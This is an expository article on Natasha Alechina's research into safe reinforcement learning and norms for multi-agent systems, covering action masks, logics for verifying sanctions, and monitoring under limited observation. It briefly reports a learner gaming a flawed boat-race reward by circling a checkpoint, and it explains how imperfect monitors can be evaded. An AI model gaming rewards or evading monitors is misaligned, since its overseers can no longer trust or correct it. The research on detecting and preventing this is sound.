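# Natasha Alechina on designing and verifying norms for multi-agent systems

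## Natasha Alechina, her view of safe AI, and norms for artificial agents

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, human or artificial, that act in a shared environment, such as cars on a road network or trading programs in a market. In a normative multi-agent system, an operator sets norms, which are rules about what the agents must or must not do, much as a city sets a traffic code for drivers. Researchers in this field study whether a set of norms will have the effect the operator intends, how to detect violations, and whether an algorithm can find suitable norms from a description of the goal. The logician and computer scientist Natasha Alechina has worked on all three problems, often with Brian Logan and Mehdi Dastani.

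Alechina trained as a logician at the University of Amsterdam, where she was a doctoral student from 1991 to 1995, according to *Natasha Alechina*, a page from the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. She was an associate professor at the University of Nottingham until October 2019 and has been one at Utrecht University since then. In September 2023 she also became professor of Safe and Responsible AI at the Open Universiteit, the Dutch distance-learning university. According to *Safe and Responsible AI*, a notice from the Dutch engineers' society KIVI, her verification techniques have been used in manufacturing and robot-assisted surgery.

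### Her public statements on safe AI

Alechina set out her general position in a public masterclass with her colleague Clara Maathuis on 24 June 2024. Their slides, *Safe & Responsible AI*, define AI safety as ensuring that a system operates as intended and causes no unintended harm. Her test cases are whether the system could talk to vulnerable people or fly an aeroplane. One slide gives a capitalised "NO" to the question of whether training or modification could make large language models, the systems behind chatbots, 100% reliable. Her reason is that such a model is a summary of text, with no notion of facts or of the real world. She distinguishes the model from the software around it, which can look up current information, call mathematical functions and intercept undesirable output.

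Her inaugural lecture, which the Open Universiteit scheduled for 1 November 2024, took up the same theme. In a preview of the lecture, the Dutch IT publication Computable reported her view that the basic problem with learned systems is that we do not know what they have learned. She said this limits their use, for example in robot vehicles, whose accident rate she considered unacceptable, and in aircraft, which still need human pilots. She proposed combining machine learning with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs that people can inspect and verify, and checking the model's output. If a model drafts a medical treatment plan, for instance, a separate procedure could test the plan against the prescribed guidelines.

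These remarks are now two years old, and some have held up better than others. "A summary of text" no longer describes well what language models can do, since they now write formal proofs of mathematical theorems. These proofs are also a good example of the checking she recommended. Once a proof is in the language of Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, the Lean checker decides whether it is correct, as the science journalist Mols explains. This works even though the proof comes from an untrusted source, as the seminar announcement *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* from Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars points out, so a reader who trusts the checker does not need to trust the model.

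Her concern still applies to everything that has no such checker. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) wrote that AI agents produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to verify it has not kept pace. Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. For a treatment plan, someone first has to translate the medical guidelines correctly into a form that a program can check.

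The other option is to verify the learned system itself. A typical question is whether every slightly altered version of a picture of a pig still gets the label "pig". In 2024 Alechina said the available tools could handle "smallish" neural networks. Her example was TaxiNet, a network of roughly 10,000 nodes that uses images from an aircraft's nosewheel camera to estimate how far the plane has strayed from the centre line. Verification showed that noisy images could make the network estimate a large deviation when there was none. She suggested that it would be better to constrain the learning process from the start.

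### The cliff example and action masking

She illustrates constrained learning with a grid that has a start square in one corner, a goal in another and a cliff along the edge between them. The agent loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 100 for falling off the cliff, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, collects rewards and penalties, and gradually settles on the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that scores highest. Without constraints, it learns about the cliff by falling off, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable for a real vehicle.

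In safe reinforcement learning, as Alechina presents it, the designer writes a logical formula that describes what is safe. An algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of states, which blocks unsafe actions before the agent tries them. One can then prove that any policy the agent learns will conform to the formula. The automaton should also block as little as possible. Alechina (2023) illustrated this in an earlier talk, *Pure Past Action Masking*, with a car heading towards a cliff. The automaton should rule out driving straight on but leave the car free to stop or turn.

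The talk is based on a paper by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), *Pure-Past Action Masking*. They started from an existing device called a shield. To build a shield, an algorithm takes a safety rule about the system's whole future behaviour and a simplified model of the environment, then treats the situation as a game in which the agent must stay safe whatever the environment does. In the worst case, the computation time grows double exponentially with the length of the rule.

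With an action mask, the designer attaches to each action a condition about the past, and the agent may take the action only when the condition is true. This method does not use the game. The conditions use two main temporal operators. "Yesterday *p*" is true if *p* held one step ago, and "*p* since *q*" is true if *q* held at some point and *p* has held ever since.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never run empty or fill up, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds to spare the valve. The mask permits opening the valve only if the level is at most 93 litres and, if the valve is currently closed, it was also closed at the two preceding steps. The limit of 93 litres, which is not in the original rule, was chosen because three seconds of maximum inflow with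 no outflow would add 6 litres, bringing the tank to 99.

Whether a condition of this kind is true now depends only on which of its parts were true one step ago and what holds at present, so the mask needs just one bit of memory per part, however long the history. Varricchione and colleagues add those bits to the state on which the learner bases its choices. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning on the enlarged state can still find the best policy among those that obey the mask. The number of states grows at most exponentially with the length of the conditions.

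In one experiment, a robot serves four guests at a party. It must give no alcohol to children and bring each guest no more than one drink and one snack. They compared the mask with a "restraining bolt", which rewards the robot for complying but does not stop it from breaking the rules. The robot with the bolt had a median of 164.5 violations, while the masked robot could not commit any. The masked robot also learned the deliveries faster because it had fewer actions to try. A second experiment used a boat race with a flaw in its rewards. An ordinary learner exploited the flaw by moving back and forth over one checkpoint and made no net progress, while the masked learner sailed proper laps.

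The guarantee depends on the conditions being right, though. If the designer of the water tank had written 95 instead of 93, the agent would have obeyed the mask and the tank could still have overflowed. A shield calculates such numbers automatically but needs a model of the environment, and Varricchione and colleagues recommend masks mainly where it is straightforward to derive the permitted actions from the safety rule. Their theorem also assumes that the mask always leaves the agent at least one action. Checking whether an action is permissible can sometimes take a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a design and testing it against the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. That paper studies how to learn the mask, in which case safety would depend on how well the mask was learned.

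### Why use norms?

Masking an agent requires being able to intervene before it acts, which is often impossible in an open multi-agent system. Morales, in a dissertation on computing norms, describes such systems as ones in which third parties may develop the agents, the population may change over time, and nobody knows the agents' behaviour beforehand. For example, a road authority did not write the software of every car on its roads, and the manufacturers may not want to share it.

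A traffic authority controls the road, so it can put up lights, measure speeds and send out fines without access to a car's code or knowledge of where its owner wants to go. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a framework called OPERA that rests on this idea. Its designers specify the goals and norms of the whole society separately from the agents, because the agents may not want what the society needs.

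An operator can make agents follow a norm in two ways. Regimentation makes violation impossible, as when a ticket barrier keeps people without a ticket off the platform. Enforcement leaves violation possible but attaches a sanction to it. If the platform is open, for example, an inspector may fine anyone travelling without a ticket. A library that charges for late books also relies on enforcement, since it can't retrieve them from borrowers' homes. The action mask described in the previous section is a form of regimentation.

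Regimentation and sanctions make different demands on the operator. Alechina, Logan and Dastani (2018) explain in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* that to regiment a norm from outside, the operator needs control over the effects of actions, for example the power to withhold a message or undo a change. ISLANDER, a tool for designing electronic institutions, takes this approach to every norm, so agents in its institutions can never violate one. To impose sanctions, the operator needs to observe violations. A city can fine speeding drivers only if it can measure their speed, and imperfect monitors cause further problems.

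*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (2025), a paper by Alechina, Logan and Giuseppe Perelli, points out that some actions cost more to control than others. Keeping people without tickets out of a metro station, for instance, may be cheaper than keeping them out of an open-air concert. Norms also impose unequal costs on the people who live under them. A smoking ban, for example, takes nothing from a non-smoker.

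Alechina, Logan and Dastani see flexibility as an advantage of sanctions. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital can break the speed limit and pay the fine, which a speed limiter built into the car would prevent. But a rich driver can do the same without an emergency. An operator who knows nothing about the agents' goals does not know what size of fine will deter them, so any claim that sanctions will work has to assume something about what the agents care about or can afford, whereas regimentation needs no such assumption.

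### A crossing with four states

Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues list questions that a legislator drafting traffic rules for a city might ask before the rules come into force. Could the rules oblige a driver to grant and refuse right of way at the same time? Could a pedestrian and a vehicle both have permission to cross, and so collide? To answer by calculation, she needs a model of the traffic, usually a transition system, which is a set of states and the possible steps between them.

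A very small one has two cars at an unmarked crossing. At each step each car either waits or goes. There are four states, *waiting*, *car 1 through*, *car 2 through* and *crash*, and the system starts in *waiting*. From there the next state depends on both choices:

| | Car 2 waits | Car 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 waits** | *waiting* | *car 2 through* |
| **Car 1 goes** | *car 1 through* | *crash* |

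Each of the other three states leads only back to itself, so the model leaves out whatever happens after the first car is through. A run is one complete course of events from the initial state. In one run, both cars wait twice and then car 1 goes. In another, they both go at once and crash. In a third, they wait forever.

Some run reaches *car 1 through*, but only if car 2 stays put at the right moment. A much stronger claim is that car 1 can *ensure* that it gets through. For that it needs a strategy, a plan that fixes its action after every possible history, and the plan must succeed whatever car 2 does. Car 1 has no such strategy, because it has to go at some point to get through, and car 2 may go at the same moment. Car 1 can ensure that there is no crash, but only by waiting forever. Together, the two cars can ensure that car 1 gets through by agreeing that car 2 will wait.

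Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a language for claims of the stronger kind. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the group C has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do, and F means "now or at some later point". In the example, ⟨⟨car 1⟩⟩F(*car 1 through*) is false, but ⟨⟨car 1, car 2⟩⟩F(*car 1 through*) is true. A richer version, ATL*, allows more complicated patterns of events in place of φ.

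Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a model satisfies a formula. The algorithm works backwards to check "some run reaches *car 1 through*". It starts with a set containing only the target state and keeps adding every state that has at least one step into the set, until nothing changes. It adds *waiting* in the first round, so the answer is yes. The algorithm uses a stricter test for "car 1 can ensure *car 1 through*". It adds a state only if car 1 has an action there whose possible outcomes are all already in the set. In *waiting*, going might end in *crash* and waiting might end in *car 2 through*, so the algorithm adds nothing and the answer is no.

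If the operator puts a red light in front of car 2 and regiments it, car 2 cannot go, and the right-hand column of the table disappears. Going now always takes car 1 to *car 1 through*, so the same algorithm returns yes. But the light also removes every run in which car 2 gets through, which car 2's owner is unlikely to accept. An alternating light would be fairer, but it has to keep track of whose turn it is. Norms that keep track of such information are called dynamic norms.

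If the operator fines car 2 for going but doesn't prevent it, the right-hand column stays, with a penalty attached. Whether car 1 can ensure its crossing then depends on whether car 2 is willing or able to pay, so the calculation has to include an explicit assumption about that.

### What the complexity classes mean in practice

A person can do all this on paper for the crossing. For a real system, it matters how fast the work grows with the size of the input, and complexity classes sort problems by that growth in the worst case. Alechina, Logan and Dastani place model checking for ATL in polynomial time, the least demanding class relevant here. The work can still be large because the input includes the whole transition system, which grows quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no properties give more than a billion states.

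Above polynomial time, each class in this table contains the ones before it.

| Class | Definition | Practical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| NP | A proposed solution is quick to check, though perhaps slow to find | Good solvers often cope with large cases, but some cases defeat them |
| PSPACE | The memory needed grows polynomially; the time may grow exponentially | Feasible when the difficult part of the input is short |
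| EXPTIME | The time grows exponentially, roughly like 2ⁿ | At size 30, about a billion steps; small inputs only, unless they have helpful structure |
| 2EXPTIME | One exponential on top of another, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ | At size 6, about 18 billion billion steps; very short specifications |

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) give an example from the first row in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*. They start with records of agents' behaviour, each labelled with whether the system met its objective, and look for a norm that fits the labels. This problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP.

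Model checking for linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing what happens along a run, is PSPACE-complete. It is more practical than that suggests, because one method takes time that is exponential in the length of the formula but only proportional to the size of the system. This suits operators, who tend to have short rules and large systems. The shields described earlier take double exponential time in the length of the safety rule, and computing norms from a goal can take as long or longer.

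These are all worst-case results, and Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues warned against reading too much into them. They noted that in other fields, many problems become tractable in practice even though the worst case is not. To find the "practical complexity" of analysing norms, they proposed building tools, letting other people use them on real cases and revising the theory accordingly. The tools they surveyed in 2013 had been tested only in small case studies.

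## Checking whether norms and sanctions will have their intended effect

A fine, unlike the regimented red light at the crossing, removes no steps from the transition system. Whether it applies often depends on a deadline for complying. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2013), in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, worked out how to check such norms. In one example, the designer of an electronic marketplace wants traders to register before exchanging goods and to pay on time. Alechina and her colleagues describe the environment and the norms separately, partly because norms change more often and partly so that a designer can try different sets of norms on the same environment.

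### Conditional norms

A conditional norm consists of a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The marketplace's payment rule could be written as (*won*, O(*paid*), *due*, *fine*). A buyer who has won an auction must pay by the due date or receive a fine. The registration rule could be written as (*joined*, P(*traded*), *registered*, *warning*). Someone who has opened an account may not trade until they have registered, so the "deadline" here is the event that lifts the prohibition.

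A norm is detached, or in force, once its condition holds, and it stays in force even if the condition stops holding. The buyer violates the payment rule if the due date arrives before the payment, and the trader violates the registration rule by trading before registering. Once an agent has obeyed or violated a norm, the norm lapses until its condition detaches it again.

A payment made in the same state as the due date is on time, and a trade made in the same state as registration is allowed. A buyer who wins on the due date and has not paid violates the norm immediately. If the due date never arrives, a buyer who never pays does not violate the norm, so the designer has to make sure that deadlines occur.

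The 2013 formula for violations contains a slip. It requires that the due date holds at present and that neither the payment nor the due date has occurred since the win. Because the operator "since" covers the present state, these requirements contradict each other unless the win falls on the due date, so only such a win could lead to a violation. The version that the same three researchers published in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* in 2018 corrects this by adding the operator "yesterday", which moves the test back one step.

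### Three runs through a marketplace

A small model of the marketplace has five states for one buyer. The buyer moves from *bidding* to *won* or *lost*. A winner either pays and moves to *paid*, or lets the due date pass and moves to *unpaid*. A loser also moves to *unpaid*, because the due date arrives and the account shows no payment. Each of the states *paid* and *unpaid* leads only to itself, and *due* holds only in *unpaid*.

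| Run | What happens to the payment norm | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| *bidding, won, paid, paid, …* | Detached in *won*, obeyed in *paid* | 0 |
| *bidding, won, unpaid, unpaid, …* | Detached in *won*, violated on first reaching *unpaid* | 1 |
| *bidding, lost, unpaid, unpaid, …* | Never detached | 0 |

The defaulting winner and the loser both end up in the state *unpaid*, but only the winner has broken a rule. If the designer marked *unpaid* as a violation, the loser would be fined too. Whether a violation has occurred therefore depends on the run, not just the state. The designer could split *unpaid* into two states, but the number of copies might double with each norm. Alechina and colleagues instead unfold the transition system into a tree where each node stands for a history, which is a finite path from the start.

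A normative update is this tree with the norms applied. In the example, the update adds *fine* to the history *bidding, won, unpaid* and leaves *bidding, lost, unpaid* unchanged. If the operator regiments the payment norm, perhaps by collecting the money automatically, the update removes the run in which the winner doesn't pay. They assume that regimentation leaves at least one run in the tree. This is a weak assumption, since a badly designed set of norms could make it impossible to win an auction and still satisfy the assumption by leaving the runs in which the buyer loses.

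### Outcomes and their price in sanctions

Sanction bounds limit the sanctions agents may incur, which makes it possible to check what agents can achieve within those limits. Each bound is a multiset, a collection in which items can repeat. The bound {*fine, fine, warning*} allows at most two fines and one warning, 0 allows no sanctions, and ∞ allows any number. The logic never converts one sanction into another, so a bound of two fines does not cover a run with a single warning.

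The logic for one agent is computation tree logic with sanctions (CTLS). The formula E≤Z F(φ) means that some run from the present point reaches φ and stays within the bound Z. The bound applies to the whole run, so it includes any sanctions that come after the agent reaches φ.

Designers want to check two kinds of property. One is liveness, which means that a good outcome is still possible with an acceptable level of sanctions. In the marketplace, E≤0 F(*paid*) is true at *bidding*, because the buyer can win and pay without being fined.

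A safety property says that agents cannot reach a bad outcome without incurring sanctions above a given bound. Immediately after a win, ¬E≤0 F(*unpaid*) is true because every path to *unpaid* incurs a fine. At *bidding* the same formula is false, but only because losers can reach *unpaid* without a fine, which is harmless. The designer therefore has to evaluate the formula immediately after a win. If the bound is raised to one fine, the formula becomes false there too, because a winner can avoid paying by incurring a single fine.

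CTLS treats everything that happens as the choice of a single agent. ATLS handles groups by extending ATL in the same way that CTLS extends CTL. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤Z F(φ) means that the group C has a strategy that guarantees φ will eventually hold and under which its members never incur more than Z in sanctions.

Suppose payments go through a bank that may delay them. After a win, E≤0 F(*paid*) is true, because the money gets through on time in some runs. But ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩≤0 F(*paid*) is false, because the buyer cannot make the bank act on time. ⟨⟨buyer, bank⟩⟩≤0 F(*paid*) is true. An operator who checked only the CTLS formula would not notice that the norm can penalise buyers who did everything right.

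Each norm in ATLS applies to a named agent, so the designer has to break a norm for a group down into individual norms. How the members of a group should share a fine was left for future work.

### How hard the check is

Alechina and colleagues prove that checking a CTLS formula on a normative update is PSPACE-complete. To show that the problem is at least this hard, they start from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. An example of such a formula is "there is a value of *p* such that, for every value of *q*, *p* or *q* is true", which holds because one can make *p* true.

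They turn each formula into a transition system. A run first passes through a fork for each variable, where it takes the branch for "true" or "false". It then moves down through the parts of the formula to a single variable, where it passes through a second fork for that variable. It reaches a success state only if the second value makes that part of the formula true. The second value can differ from the first, but the norms attach a sanction to any difference. The original formula is true exactly when a run can succeed without a sanction, whatever values the "for every" variables take.

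In the example, if *p* is true, the run can go to *p*, repeat "true" and succeed. If *p* and *q* are both false, the run can succeed only through a contradiction, which incurs a sanction. The norms work as a memory here, and *n* norms can produce 2ⁿ combinations of norms in force, even if the transition system is small.

The claim that polynomial memory is enough for ATLS has a proof of only two sentences. The algorithm guesses a strategy for the group, deletes all moves that do not follow it and checks what remains. But a strategy can prescribe different actions after different histories, and the proof does not show that such a strategy always fits into polynomial memory. The survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* calls the problem PSPACE-complete for both logics, but cites the 2013 paper and adds no new proof.

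The problem is PSPACE-hard because it includes the single-agent problem as a special case. An exponential-time method is to add a record of the norms in force and the sanctions so far to each state, then run the ordinary ATL algorithm on the enlarged system. It is less clear whether one can improve on this bound, because games over many changing yes-or-no facts often need exponential time.

For practical use, Alechina and her co-authors translate sanction bounds into a temporal logic with past operators, for which algorithms already exist. "At most two fines" becomes "the buyer does not violate the payment norm three times", with the three violations written as a nested pattern of wins, missing payments and due dates. The past operators handle norms that were already in force before now. As printed, the translation counts a payment on the due date as late, which conflicts with the definition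 of a violation. Replacing "due" with "due and not paid" fixes this.

If each norm has its own sanction, the method takes time exponential in the length of the formula. If several norms share a sanction, such as the same fine for late payment and late delivery, the time can grow doubly exponentially. They mention another algorithm for this case that is exponential only in the sanction bound and polynomial in the size of the system, but omit it for lack of space. For groups, they translate into ATL* with past operators and note only that the problem is decidable.

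Some researchers doubt that temporal logic can express real norms. Guido Governatori argued this at a 2015 conference on AI and law. In his example, nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation, but destroying the information unread excuses the violation. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless collecting personal information is permitted. Governatori's formalisation of these rules in LTL accepted a run in which someone collected medical information without authorisation.

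*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* replies that this formalisation treats "permitted" as "will eventually happen", which means something completely different. Alechina, Dastani and Logan write one LTL formula for compliant runs, one for runs in which every violation is excused, and one for runs with an unexcused violation. Every run satisfies exactly one of the three, and the troublesome run counts as a violation. This resolves the example, but a designer still has to find the right formulas for each new law.

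### What agents will do

Even a correct check shows the operator only what agents *can* do at a given price. Whether winners in the marketplace will default also depends on their preferences, which the model leaves out.

One response is to build agents that weigh sanctions against their goals. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presented N-2APL, a programming language for such agents. When a norm comes into force, the agent receives a message and ranks the obligation among its goals by how important it is to avoid the sanction. The paper's example is a conference reviewer who must return a review before a deadline or be blacklisted. If a family emergency matters more, the reviewer may give up the review and accept the blacklisting.

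An N-2APL agent considers its plans from the highest priority to the lowest. It keeps a plan if all deadlines can still be met and the plan does not break a prohibition of higher priority. This is fast, but it may miss the best combination of plans, which is an NP-complete problem to find. For example, if plans A, B and C are equally important and A is incompatible with both B and C, the agent may keep only A, although B and C together would achieve more. N-2APL also leaves out deadlines for prohibitions to keep scheduling tractable, so it cannot fully represent the marketplace's registration rule.

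In N-2APL, a higher-priority goal outweighs any number of lower-priority ones. If a buyer ranks keeping the money above avoiding a fine, ten fines will deter the buyer no better than one. Even if a safety formula correctly showed that defaulting would incur at least ten fines, the buyer would still default. The operator would need a different kind of sanction, such as expulsion from the marketplace.

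Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, assign numerical penalties to rule violations and add them up. One of their test cases is a self-driving car with an urgent goal. In an earlier version of the framework, an agent in "risky" mode took the shortest plan and ignored the rules, so it treated driving on while pedestrians were crossing as no worse than entering a closed road. The new version chooses the plan with the lowest total penalty.

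However, the result is only as reliable as the numbers used. On their initial scale from 1 to 3, both of these violations carry a penalty of 3 points, and they say the penalty for ignoring pedestrians needs refining. They also suggest that policymakers could look for weaknesses in a policy by simulating agents with different attitudes to compliance. The simulations would give an operator some idea of what real agents will do, if those agents resemble the simulated ones.

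Another response is to include the agents' preferences in the check. Bulling and Dastani's *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011) takes this idea from mechanism design, the part of game theory that studies how to set rules so that self-interested players bring about a desired outcome. Each agent has an ordered list of LTL formulas, each with a number, and the value of a run to the agent is the number for the first formula it satisfies. For example, a buyer might assign 10 to keeping the money without a fine, 5 to paying and 0 to everything else. This buyer defaults if there is no fine and pays if there is one. A buyer who instead assigns 7 to keeping the money despite a fine will default either way.

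With several agents, the best choice for one may depend on what the others do, so Alechina and her colleagues look at Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. A set of norms succeeds if every equilibrium leads to a run that the operator wants. In their example, two agents each show heads or tails. Under one set of preferences, both gain a point if they show different sides, which leads to a state the operator wants to avoid. Adding a norm whose sanction changes that state prevents the agents from choosing different sides. In the new equilibria they show the same side, which achieves the operator's aim but gains the agents nothing.

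Under their 2011 definition, a set of norms also succeeds if there is no equilibrium. This can happen because the agents in this framework do not randomise. For example, if one agent wants the sides to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them always has a reason to switch. The norms would then pass the check even though there is no prediction of how the agents will behave, so a designer should also confirm that an equilibrium exists.

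The operator does not need to know the agents' exact preferences, but the true ones must be among those the operator considers. This is hard to ensure in an open marketplace with agents from many developers, and the more possibilities the operator includes, the harder it becomes to find norms that work for all of them. Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, also ask whether any suitable norms exist, which is a form of norm synthesis. They place the complexity of their framework for Nash equilibria at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. That is no harder than checking CTLS, and may be easier, but the norms in the 2011 version are also simpler because they judge single states and have no deadlines.

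### Logics in which the rules can change

In all this work, the designer first changes the system and then evaluates a formula on the result. Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, put the change inside the formula. Their logic ATL-D extends ATL with operators for "after granting these actions, φ holds" and "after revoking these actions, φ holds". The designer can then use one formula to compare several changes or to make them one after another.

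In their example, two robots must bring an oxygen tank from the salon to a patient's room. The salon, a warm balcony and the patient's room form a circle, and the robots have to move in the same direction. One robot can go left or right and the other only left, so they have to cross the balcony, where the heat is bad for the tank. If the operator grants the second robot the action "right", they can reach the patient in one step. If the operator also revokes "left" from the first robot everywhere except in the patient's room, they cannot enter the balcony before they have delivered the tank. A single ATL-D formula expresses that both changes together have this effect.

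Model checking for ATL-D takes polynomial time, as it does for ATL. Galimullin and colleagues show that revoking actions can reproduce some earlier formal accounts of social laws, which forbid particular actions in particular states. But revoking an action is regimentation, and ATL-D has no sanctions or deadlines. It also distinguishes states by what is true in them now or could become true later, so an update could not affect a defaulting winner and a loser in *unpaid* differently unless the model recorded who had won. Every agent must keep at least one action, so if an update would remove all of an agent's actions in some state, the agent keeps all of them there.

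In an extended version of the logic, agents may be unsure which state they are in, and an update can give them information. If an operator grants a robot an action only in the salon, and the robot notices that it now has this action, it can infer that it is in the salon. A robot can also know that it cannot reach the patient now but could after a particular update, which would give it a reason to ask for that update.

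In ATL-D, the formula fixes the changes in advance. Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026), in *On Angels and Demons*, study changes made in response to events while the system is running. A "traveller" moves through a transition system. Before each move, a "demon" may permanently remove steps and an "angel" may add some, each within a cost limit. In one example, a security engineer plays the demon and removes the connections to an administration module before a user can reach it. In another, an angel adds a way out of an error state, but this only gives the user the option of leaving.

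Model checking is PSPACE-complete when there is only a demon or only an angel, and it needs at most exponential memory when there are both. In these formulas, whoever changes the system incurs the costs, whereas in CTLS and ATLS the agents do.

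## Detecting violations when monitoring is limited or costly

The check in the previous section assumes that the operator sees every violation, but operators often can't. A university may send reminders to lecturers who don't return proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, though it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. On a long motorway, cameras along the whole road would cost too much. Both examples come from *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014). Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith add in *Monitoring norms* that some facts are observable in principle but take too much computation to check.

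An operator in this position can change the norm to suit the available monitor, or get someone else to do the monitoring.

### What a monitor can tell apart

With full information, monitoring is easy and needs only one flag per norm. The algorithm sets the flag when the norm comes into force, checks each new state for a violation while the flag is set, and clears it once the agent has obeyed. It processes each state once, and its memory use does not grow with the length of the run.

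To do this, the algorithm has to find out in every state whether the condition, the behaviour and the deadline hold. Alechina and colleagues define a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about a state. Two states are indistinguishable if the monitor gives the same answers in both, and two runs are indistinguishable if their states are, step by step. The monitor returns one of three verdicts on a run:

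- *violated*, if every run indistinguishable from it violates the norm
- *obeyed*, if none of them does
- *undefined*, if some do and some don't

A monitor is perfect for a norm if it never returns *undefined*.

Their example is a ringway with a limit of 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. A car passes position 1, then position 2 at 60, 70 or 80 mph, then position 3. The limit could be written as a prohibition, (*position 1*, P(*position 2 at 70 or 80*), *position 3*), or as an obligation, (*position 1*, O(*position 2 at 60*), *position 3*). A car doing 70 violates the prohibition at position 2 but violates the obligation only at position 3, the deadline.

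Suppose the monitor can identify the car's position, but its camera only detects whether the speed is above 70. The runs at 60 and 70 then produce the same answers throughout. The run at 60 obeys the norm and the run at 70 violates it, so the verdict on both is *undefined*. The monitor can distinguish the run at 80 from the other two, and its verdict on that run is *violated*. No complete lap gets the verdict *obeyed*, so the monitor can't confirm that a driver who kept to 60 obeyed the norm.

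### Fitting the norm to the monitor

A camera that could also detect whether a car is doing exactly 60 would make the monitor perfect. If that is too expensive, the operator can weaken the norm. A norm approximates the original if it uses only conditions the monitor can check and if, in every transition system that fits the background facts, every run that violates it also violates the original. An approximation is optimal if no other approximation detects a violation that it misses.

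The definition covers every transition system because a norm that suits only the current one could fail after a small change. For example, if every car happened to pass a petrol station just before position 1, the operator could use "at the petrol station" as the condition. If a slip road then opened beyond the petrol station, the norm would miss the cars that joined there.

The algorithm constructs the optimal approximation by going through all possible patterns of answers. For each part of the norm, it can choose a narrow version, which includes only the patterns that guarantee the part is true, or a wide version, which includes every pattern compatible with the part being true.

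| Part of the norm | Obligation | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | narrow | narrow |
| Required or forbidden behaviour | wide | narrow |
| Deadline | narrow | wide |

Each choice treats ambiguous behaviour as compliant. At position 2 of the ringway, the two possible patterns are "70 or below" and "above 70". The first includes a lawful 60, so only the second guarantees forbidden behaviour, and the prohibition becomes (*position 1*, P(*position 2 above 70*), *position 3*). The obligation becomes a duty to pass position 2 at 70 or below, so the effective limit under either norm is now 70. (The 2014 paper mistakenly prints the opposite pattern for the obligation.)

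| Speed at position 2 | Original norm | Verdict on the original | Verdict on the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | obeyed | *undefined* | *obeyed* |
| 70 | violated | *undefined* | *obeyed* |
| 80 | violated | *violated* | *violated* |

Under the new norm, the car doing 70 goes undetected, but nobody who kept to 60 is fined. Alechina and colleagues prove that their construction is always optimal and never penalises an agent who obeyed the original norm.

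This guarantee assumes that the monitor's answers and the background facts are correct. In the university example, the background facts might include "proper feedback always contains text". A lecturer who sends a page of nonsense with a grade would then escape the reminder, which is the kind of error the method accepts. But a lecturer who records excellent spoken feedback would unfairly get a reminder, because proper feedback doesn't always contain text.

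An approximation can also be useless. If the limit were 70 and the camera could only detect whether a driver was going faster than 60, no reading would prove that the driver was speeding, so the optimal approximation would be a norm that nobody can violate.

Drivers who learn how the camera works can do 70 without being caught. The designer therefore needs to repeat the check from the previous section with the approximated norms, to see whether their effect is still close enough to the intended one.

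The method also takes the monitor as given, so it doesn't help much with choosing one. A motorway operator might have to choose between a few accurate cameras and many crude ones. The accurate cameras miss all speeding between them, and the crude ones miss slight speeding everywhere. Neither set of missed violations contains the other, so the definition of "optimal" can't rank the two options. Criado, in *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, objects that research on monitoring often assumes that monitoring has no cost, and presents a monitor that selects which resources to deploy.

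Computing an approximation can take exponential time, since ten yes-or-no questions already have 1,024 patterns of answers. Alechina and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid, because the problem is at least as hard as finding an interpolant, a formula that links two others using only the vocabulary they share. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some interpolants are exponentially long, so just writing them down would take exponential time. But the operator has to compute the approximation only once, before the system starts running.

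### Paying agents to monitor each other

Approximation is less useful when a violation is easy to recognise but checking for violations everywhere would cost the operator too much. An example is a website that could be sued if its users post defamatory comments or copyrighted images. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016), Alechina, Halpern and colleagues propose that users check each other's posts before they appear. Fines could pay for the checks, but in an open system an agent that owes a fine can leave and return under a new identity.

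They use tokens instead, a virtual currency that can only be spent on posting. Submitting a posting costs one token, and finding a bad one earns several. Suppose first that violations are accidental and that each posting is bad with probability *b*. The reward for finding a bad posting is then 1/*b* tokens. If one posting in five is bad, the reward is five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough to submit one posting.

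Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent at random to submit a posting. If the agent has a token, it gives one to another randomly chosen agent whose holdings are below a maximum.
2. Every agent with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers to monitor, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the monitor finds a violation, the system discards the posting, and a randomly chosen agent with at least 1/*b* tokens pays the monitor the reward.

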